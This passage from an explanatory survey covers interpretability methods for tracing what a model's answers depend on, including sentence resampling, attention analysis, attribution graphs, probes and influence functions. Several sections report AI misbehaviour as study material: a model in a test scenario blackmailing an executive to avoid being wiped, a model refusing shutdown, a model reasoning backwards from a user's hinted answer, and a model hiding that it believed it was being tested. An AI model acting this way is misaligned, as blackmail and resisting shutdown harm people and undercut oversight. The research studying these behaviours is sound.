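The third step is needed because models often restate the sentence. Suppose 90 of the 100 rollouts with the sentence give the right answer. In the other batch, 60 rollouts restate the sentence, and 54 of them are right. The other 40 say something different, and 8 of them are right. The whole batch is right 62% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.28 nats. The 40 rollouts that differ are right 20% of the time, which gives 1.36 nats. If the restatements lead to the same answers as the original, including them brings the two distributions closer together and lowers the score, although an appendix to the paper suggests that the unfiltered score may overestimate sentences that the model keeps restating.

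To compare meanings, an *embedding model* converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the software calculates how similar the lists are. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. This threshold was the median for all pairs of originals and replacements, so about half of the replacements count as different regardless of meaning. Another set of problems would give another threshold. Similarity is also only a rough guide to meaning. "It stays cold for twelve hours" and "it stays cold for two hours" share most of their words, so the filter might discard the replacement that matters to the clinic.

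An older measure, based on Lanham and colleagues' early answering, forces the model to answer before and after a sentence and scores the sentence by the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. This is misleading when the answer needs a calculation that the model reliably writes near the end. Forced answers are wrong until that point, so the earlier sentences that led to the calculation get no credit. Resampling can credit those sentences because it lets the model reach the calculation.

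### Plans, doubts and calculations

*Thought Anchors* tested the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, or *trace*. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

The rollouts that keep one sentence also replace the next one, so each position needs only one batch of 100. An average trace still takes about 14,400 rollouts. If the average rollout is half as long as the trace, the total is about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the original.

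GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations were the most common (33%), followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), which include backtracking such as "Wait, is that always the case?" Calculations shifted the forced answers most, but plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. The researchers call sentences with outsized influence *thought anchors*. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also ranked higher in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and in an analysis of the first model's attention.

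This is probably because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. Once the reasoning includes a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will nearly always do the conversion, whatever its next sentence is. For the same reason, the model tends to write the same calculation again, so few rollouts remain after filtering and the scores for calculations are less certain. If an answer has a probability near one half, the standard error of the estimate is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 16 with ten.

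The pattern may not extend to other tasks. In a five-day project in early 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge invented criminal cases and resampled its reasoning on 18 cases where the verdict varied between runs. The anchors were mostly sentences that recalled facts of the case. The researchers suggest that legal reasoning depends more on weighing many facts than on following a plan. But the model also spent much of its reasoning recalling facts, so these sentences could make up most of the anchors without being more influential on average than other sentences.

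### Nineteen bits or twenty

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first calculated 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

The share of rollouts that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed calculating the number's decimal value and working out the bits from that. No other sentence had a higher counterfactual importance. The model then found the decimal value, 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore needs 19 bits. It noted the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic and traced the difference to the leading zero. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 gave an accuracy of 0, because the only answer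 the model had worked out by then was 20.

The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote at this point in other rollouts. Three led to a wrong answer, including "Let me think about the conversion process." One of the two that led to the right answer proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence rephrases the original plan, so the filter should discard its rollout.

Sentence 13 sets out a plan for the calculation but doesn't state how many bits the number has. Deleting it from the finished trace would leave the calculation in place, so it would probably look unimportant in a leave-one-out test. It is decisive under resampling because the model often never does the calculation without the plan.

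Bogdan and Macar warn that an intuitive reading of a transcript often misses the most important sentences. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example of two nearly identical self-checks from a geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer doesn't change. In the second, it writes that it may have put point A in the wrong place, which it had, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

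The same rollouts can also show how a sentence affects later ones. The score is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of Sᵢ on a later sentence = P(later sentence appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(later sentence appears | Tᵢ differs in meaning)

In another problem, the model had to find how many more fours than eights a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark raised the probability of each of five later sentences that rechecked the work by 0.25 to 0.32. In one of them, the model wrote that it would check the hundreds place again, where the count was already right.

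### Ideas that return

A model can also replace a sentence with something different and return to the same idea a few lines later. If the clinic's assistant skips its plan to compare cooling times but proposes it again two sentences on, the recommendation won't change, and the plan will seem unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a measure called *resilience*:

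1. Resample from the target sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, add one to the count, treat that sentence as the new target and resample from there.
4. If it is below the threshold, stop. The count is the sentence's resilience.

A resilience of 4 means that the idea came back four times before the model dropped it. Macar and colleagues then calculate a stricter importance score, which uses only the rollouts where the idea never returns:

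strict importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(answer | nothing from position i onwards resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept) )

### Why a model turned to blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from research at the AI company Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. It learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that only an executive, Kyle Johnson, can prevent this. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

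Models often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" before threatening blackmail. Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences are the reason for the threat. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models (the largest came from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families) and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

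In all four models, statements of self-preservation were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4. Their strict importance was a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which means that the probability of blackmail, or of any other outcome, changed by less than 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, scored higher. Inserting extra statements of self-preservation also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

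The high score for plans comes partly from the method. A model that sends a threatening email almost always writes down a plan to do so first, so selecting rollouts with no such plan mostly selects rollouts without blackmail, whether or not the plan caused the blackmail. Without this selection, the ordinary importance score that Macar and colleagues measured was fairly similar for all kinds of sentence. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because such a selection effect would tend to raise it.

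Even so, the result is about what the model writes, not its motive. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals", and that instruction remains when the model drops a sentence about survival. A model could also act to preserve itself without writing that it wants to. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't take it as definitive evidence about whether current models try to preserve themselves.

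### Inserted sentences and the model's own

Macar and colleagues used the same scenario to test the older practice of editing a chain by hand. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

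The effects of sentences from the first three sources on the final outcome clustered near zero. Sentences sampled on the spot had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. In slides on the same work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overrides the inserted sentence. In one trace, the model wrote that only Kyle could start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this," it went on to write about Kyle's keycard.

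The difference seems to depend more on how well a sentence fits the surrounding argument than on familiar style, since the model's own sentences from other contexts did no better than handwritten ones. A sentence sampled on the spot can respond to what the model has just written. For example, one model suggested that somebody might have Kyle's passcode and then added, "However, that's speculative." A general expression of doubt gives the model less to respond to. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the text and how specific the objection is.

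Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate reaction to each sentence, in this scenario and on mathematics problems. In the cases not shown in the table, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
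| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as sampled ones, so most of the difference in outcomes must arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics, which Macar and colleagues suggest is because a mathematical correction depends less on context.

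These results suggest that tests that insert text into a chain, as Lanham and colleagues did with mistakes written by a second model, can underestimate how much an answer depends on the chain, at least when the model is making a decision. Inserted text is sometimes effective, though. *Thought Editing* recommends inserting sentences, even random ones, into a chain as a simple baseline for steering a model.

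### Scores near zero

A sentence can have a low score because earlier text has already settled the answer. Macar and colleagues found this when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had a minuscule effect. By contrast, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the acceptance rate for all eight résumés, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

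In this experiment, Macar and colleagues used less compute per trace. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence rather than resampling one trace intensively, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The averages describe the model's general tendencies and can't explain any single decision. Some are also hard to interpret. For example, the paper reports that calling a candidate overqualified encouraged rejection, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised acceptance for four of the résumés.

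A step that the answer needs can also get a low score. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a model that can correctly work out a logical expression from any point in its chain. The result depends on the value of each part, but the model will calculate that value whenever it resamples, so writing it down doesn't change the probability of a correct answer. The paper measures the change in the probability of a chosen answer. This shows whether a step moved the model towards that answer or away from it, as well as the size of the change, while KL divergence shows only the size. The paper doesn't discard restatements, so any sentence that the model nearly always writes will score close to zero.

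By this measure, with 50 rollouts per step, only about 2% of the steps that the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems clearly changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. This was with extended reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. In extended reasoning mode, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% in the ordinary mode. The model may have known these answers at the start and written the chain as a justification, or it may have reliably worked them out in the text. Resampling gives low scores in both cases, but forcing an answer can help distinguish them. If the model fails when it has to answer immediately but succeeds when it can continue, as it did after sentence 13, it needs the remaining text to reach the correct answer.

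The same problem arises in the clinic example when a fact is in the context. Suppose the assistant writes that the cheaper refrigerator stays cold for twelve hours. If an experimenter resamples that sentence, the assistant can read the product sheet again and write the same figure. The sentence will then have a low or unreliable score, even if the recommendation depends entirely on the figure. Counterfactual substitution in the product sheet avoids this.

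### One run among many

Resampling measures how a sentence changes the outcomes of many possible runs, but the clinic received only one recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends the cheaper refrigerator in 90 of 100 runs with a certain sentence and in 60 of 100 without it. At least 30 of the 90 recommendations must have depended on the sentence, because only 60 could have occurred without it. At most 40 did, because only 40 runs in 100 fail to produce the recommendation without it. So between a third and four-ninths of the 90 recommendations depended on the sentence, and further rollouts cannot show whether the clinic's was one of them.

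Wei and colleagues also distinguish effects on a distribution of traces from effects within a single trace. Their method, AttriCoT, examines the trace the user saw and takes far less computation than resampling, but it relies on deleting text. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to studying a model offline than to monitoring it in use, because it takes so much computation.

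## Reading dependence from the model's internal activity

In the tests so far, researchers change what a model reads or writes and then look at its answer. These tests can't show whether a model in the bridge example copied 1933 or worked it out. Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine the calculation itself, even for a single answer such as the one in the clinic example.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies more from those with larger weights. Other parts of the layer then transform each token's activations separately. The twelve-hour figure in the product sheet can influence the recommendation only if attention heads carry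 it there, directly or through tokens in between.

### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

*Thought Anchors* looked for the sentences that later text attends to most, using the same 20 mathematics traces as its resampling experiments. The model has 1,920 attention heads. For each head, the researchers scored every sentence by the average attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. *Kurtosis* measures the difference:

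kurtosis = average of (a − ā)⁴ / [average of (a − ā)²]²

Here a is a sentence's score and ā is the average score. If a head gives 50 of 100 sentences one score and the other 50 a different score, its kurtosis is 1. If it gives 99 sentences the same score and the remaining one a different score, its kurtosis is 98. Heads with high kurtosis are called *receiver heads*.

Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have it on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). They attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. This only partly matches the resampling results, in which plans and expressions of uncertainty scored high but self-checks scored low.

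To test whether these heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of them. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28%, compared with 37% when they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. The difference between 28% and 37% is statistically significant, but it appeared only after they had switched off more than a quarter of the model's heads. With 256 heads off, accuracy was 49% for these heads and 53% for the others, too close to tell apart. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets, and a head can attend strongly to a sentence without changing anything that follows.

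### Blocking attention to a sentence

*Attention suppression* tests for such an effect. The experimenter runs the model over the finished trace but prevents every attention head from attending to one sentence. KL divergence then measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for each later token. Wei and colleagues called this method attention masking and used it as a baseline for AttriCoT.

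In the problem about the number of bits in 66666, suppression linked sentence 12, a plan to recheck the answer of 20, to two much later sentences. One states that 19 and 20 conflict, and the other explains the conflict by the leading zero. The method therefore shows how sentences connect, which a score for the final answer can't show.

Unlike deletion, suppression leaves the other sentences where they were. But the model can still read later restatements of the blocked sentence, so a fact it has repeated can still seem unimportant. Training also never exposed the model to such gaps in its attention.

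The researchers checked both internal measures against resampling with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.20 for suppression (0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart) and 0.22 for receiver heads. *Thought Anchors* considers this agreement substantial, given that suppression is meant to isolate direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones, and that resampling is noisy. The correlation for suppression was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so neither measure can replace resampling when an auditor wants to know whether a particular sentence mattered.

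### Swapping a fact inside the model

Attention weights show where information comes from but not what it is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the content of that information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained a substitute made up of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.

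An *attribution graph* shows which features were active on one prompt and how they affected each other and the next token. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it, the link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can read off how much each source contributed.

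Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. The premise that Dallas is in Texas comes from parametric memory, so it can't be edited in the text, but the researchers could change the resulting step inside the model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had identified with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

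This is counterfactual substitution applied to a step the model never wrote down, and the answer changed to match. But the graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed originally. This is because the researchers suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which may overpower a second route that would have been enough by itself.

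### Working backwards from a hint

In another example, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the attribution graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

Haiku's written reasoning uses 0.8 as a premise for the conclusion 4, but inside the model the premise depended on the conclusion. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new number. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed a genuine calculation, and Haiku gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

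Changing the user's number is an ordinary substitution test, and it would have exposed the dependence without access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how the hint shaped the reasoning. Resampling the sentence containing 0.8 could easily miss the dependence, because the hint would still be in the prompt.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

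Part of the gap comes from the substitute features. When features replaced the neurons in a small research model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. Each graph therefore includes correction terms that make its output match the real model's, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain. A trained reader needs an hour or two to understand one graph, which covers a single token of output.

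The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information moved from the hint to the 0.8, but not why the model attended to the hint. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to cover attention, though many questions about it remain open.

Because so much is missing, the absence of a path from a premise to the answer is weak evidence that the model didn't use the premise. A convincing path can also be misleading. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found apparent brain activity related to emotion. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, feature-based methods and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights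 are random. The Dallas and cosine examples are more credible than most because the researchers who produced those graphs tested them by intervening in the original model.

### Predicting whether an answer came from memory

Probes, the simple classifiers that Kudo and colleagues used to follow arithmetic, are far cheaper than graphs once trained. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained them to tell whether an answer came from the context or from parametric memory. This requires training examples whose source is certain, which they built from Wikipedia passages:

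1. Ask the model for a name in the passage without showing it the passage.
2. If it knows the name, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If it doesn't know the name, leave it in, so that the model has to read it.
4. Have the model complete a sentence that calls for the name, and record its activations.

Unlike counterfactual substitution, this procedure never makes the two sources conflict. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on the activations at the first generated token had an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92, averaged over the two classes. Classifiers given only the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording predicted some of the labels but not enough to explain the probe's score.

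The probes also classified 92% to more than 99% of answers correctly on two other sets of questions. A probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have done as well, because every question in one set came with a passage and none in the other did. Brink and colleagues checked for this by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still traced 92% of the answers to memory. The probe's score fell to 0.72 when an irrelevant passage happened to contain the words of the answer.

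The difficult case for the clinic is a fact that the model knows and the product sheet also states. The probe attributed 87% of answers in such cases to the context. This figure can't be checked, because nobody knows which source the model used, and the training examples excluded such cases by design. Each model also needs its own probe, and the method works poorly on answers that don't centre on a clear name.

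Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, approached the same case by running the model with and without a passage. At each selected layer, they calculated

shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

where h_with and h_without are the activations at the last token in the two runs, and v is the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier then used the shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how probable the model found the passage's text. Adding comparisons of the two outputs made almost no difference, so nearly all of the signal was in the activations.

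Some of the signal may reflect the age of the passages, since those from the training data date from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUROC by less than 0.06 in the three models tested but didn't remove the difference in date. The signal also collapsed on a benchmark that Yu and colleagues used as a negative control.

They state that their method does not certify which source the model used for a given answer. A model trained on a passage may still take the fact from the context, and a model that never saw the passage may have learned the fact from another document. The classifier predicts only what the model had the chance to learn, and the labels Trinh and colleagues used have the same limit.

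### Concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer

A model's internal concepts can also help test its written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five open-weight models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, another way of splitting activations into features, to find the features active at the answer position in both runs. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the effect:

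Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

The two runs usually had many features in common, but the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of Δp. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. The drop was generally largest in the middle-to-late layers. Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the chain of thought.

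So finding a concept in both runs doesn't show that the answer depends on it. A large Δp is better evidence of dependence, but that is a narrower claim than faithful reasoning. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and features that promote that answer may be active in both runs however the model reached it. The direct run contains no written reasoning, so removing features from it shows that the answer needs certain concepts, but not that the chain of thought supplied them. Removing them from the run with a chain of thought had a similarly large effect, but that doesn't show where the concepts came from either.

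### From complete circuits to practical monitoring

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

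One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may become a less useful record. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for the deletion and resampling tests. Lindsey also points to investigations of real incidents, which often depend on identifying what in the context drove a model's decision, the same aim as a dependency audit.

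Some newer tools translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a different readout surfaces the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than its predecessor did.

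Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on text readouts, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the clinic example, a readout might show that the assistant's activations represent a long cooling time just before it names the cheaper refrigerator. To test whether the recommendation depends on that representation, a researcher would still have to change it and see whether the recommendation changes too, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the representation of Texas.

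## Tracing a conclusion to training documents

The clinic's assistant probably learned in training that vaccines spoil when they get warm. Looking inside the model may show that it used this fact, but not which documents it learned the fact from. The most direct way to find out is another leave-one-out test, in which a researcher deletes one document from the training data, retrains the model from scratch and measures how much less probable the answer becomes.

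Nobody can remove every training document in turn and retrain the model each time. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages, so testing every passage would take 365 million more training runs. An *influence function* estimates the results of those runs from the existing model. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

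### From retraining to a formula

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the *loss* small. A language model's loss on a text is the negative log probability of that text, so a rise in loss is a drop in log probability. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The *Hessian*, H, measures the curvature of the loss, which is how the gradient changes as the weights change.

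Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a derivation that runs roughly as follows:

1. Assume that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n documents. At that point the documents' gradients cancel out.
2. Add ε times the loss on document z to the average. If ε is −1/n, this removes the document.
3. The lowest point moves until the gradients cancel again. For a small ε, this requires H × (change in weights) + ε∇L(z) = 0.
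4. Solve for the change in weights and set ε to −1/n. The result is (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Multiply by the gradient of the loss on the answer q, which converts the change in weights into a change in that loss.

influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that the answer would become less probable without the document.

The first four steps are easy to check on a model with a single weight, θ, which estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. There, the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1 and n is 4. The estimated change from removing 10 is −6/4 = −1.5, which gives a new mean of 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimated change is too small because it uses the curvature from all four numbers, and removing one takes away a quarter of that curvature. With millions of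 documents, this error is negligible for a single removal.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. Sindlinger and colleagues' larger model has only 356 million weights, but its full Hessian would have more than 10¹⁷ entries. They compared three ways around this:

- *Gradient similarity* leaves out the Hessian and checks whether the document and the answer push the weights in the same direction.
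- *TrackStar*, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates the curvature from compressed gradients and plays down the directions that dominate the gradients of the test sentences.
- *K-FAC* treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction.

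Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the formula. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ undefined or misleading. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the curvature. The formula then estimates how the trained weights would respond to a small nudge, which can differ from the result of a new training run. Retraining is also an unreliable standard for comparison, because the effect of removing one document depends heavily on chance differences between runs.

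### Facts and procedures

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test answer, an assistant refused to consent to a shutdown because it would "prefer to continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning; one was about a coalition government. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

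Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of documents. A passage's influence also fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. They could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some even more influential passages.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each of two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the model with 7 billion parameters, and 30% for the one with 35 billion. They almost never included the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million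 documents. A document that influenced the answer to one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to the others, and the top documents often used code or formulas to show how to calculate a slope.

A remembered fact therefore seems to have a more specific source than a method of calculation does. The two percentages are hard to interpret, though, because Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and because the documents that taught a fact may not have been in their sample.

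### Removing the knowledge and looking for its source

A document can have a high influence score without having taught the model anything about the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that these scores performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a model's weights can change without changing its behavior.

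Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on knowledge whose source they had checked by retraining. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens and proceeded in three steps:

1. Find and remove every training sentence that contains a certain grammatical pattern or fact.
2. Train a second model without those sentences, and keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
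3. Compute influence scores for the first model's answers, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences are of the kind removed in step 1.

To get the scores in the last column of the table, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the answer from its influence on the right version.

| Knowledge removed | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after removal | Sentences of the right kind in the top ten, best method |
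|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

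K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was generally the weakest.

The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right name first in three differently worded sentences. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence in which they could find both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

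Most facts survived the deletions. The first Common Corpus model had learned 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in its training data. After the deletions, the second model got 61 of these right and 52 wrong. With Wikipedia, 398 facts survived and 261 did not. The filter may have missed some ways of writing the names, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. Deleting sentences can also help, since a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Overall accuracy fell so little because the second models got some facts right that the first models had got wrong, 30 with Common Corpus and 158 with Wikipedia.

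For the facts that did disappear, the top-ranked sentences were often only loosely related to them. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned just one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

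The figures for facts are low partly because a sentence with only one of the names counted as a miss, even if removing it along with others had erased the fact. The test also shows only whether high-scoring sentences matter as a group, not whether a sentence's score predicts the effect of removing it alone.

### Keyword search as a rival

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can find documents that support an answer but can't test whether the answer depends on them. It is still a useful baseline, because a compute-intensive influence score is hard to justify if it finds no more than a keyword search does.

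In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on the "which girls" questions and did worse on everything else, including facts. The result for facts is due in large part to subtracting the wrong version's score from the right version's. If the two versions are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", "Paris" cancels out and BM25 is left searching for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the right version alone, BM25 improved substantially.

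In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, and varied the number of differently worded documents for each fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, they measured what share of those documents were among the N that each attribution method scored highest. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another gradient-based method. BM25 performed well throughout, but the functions had unique names, which makes keyword search unusually easy.

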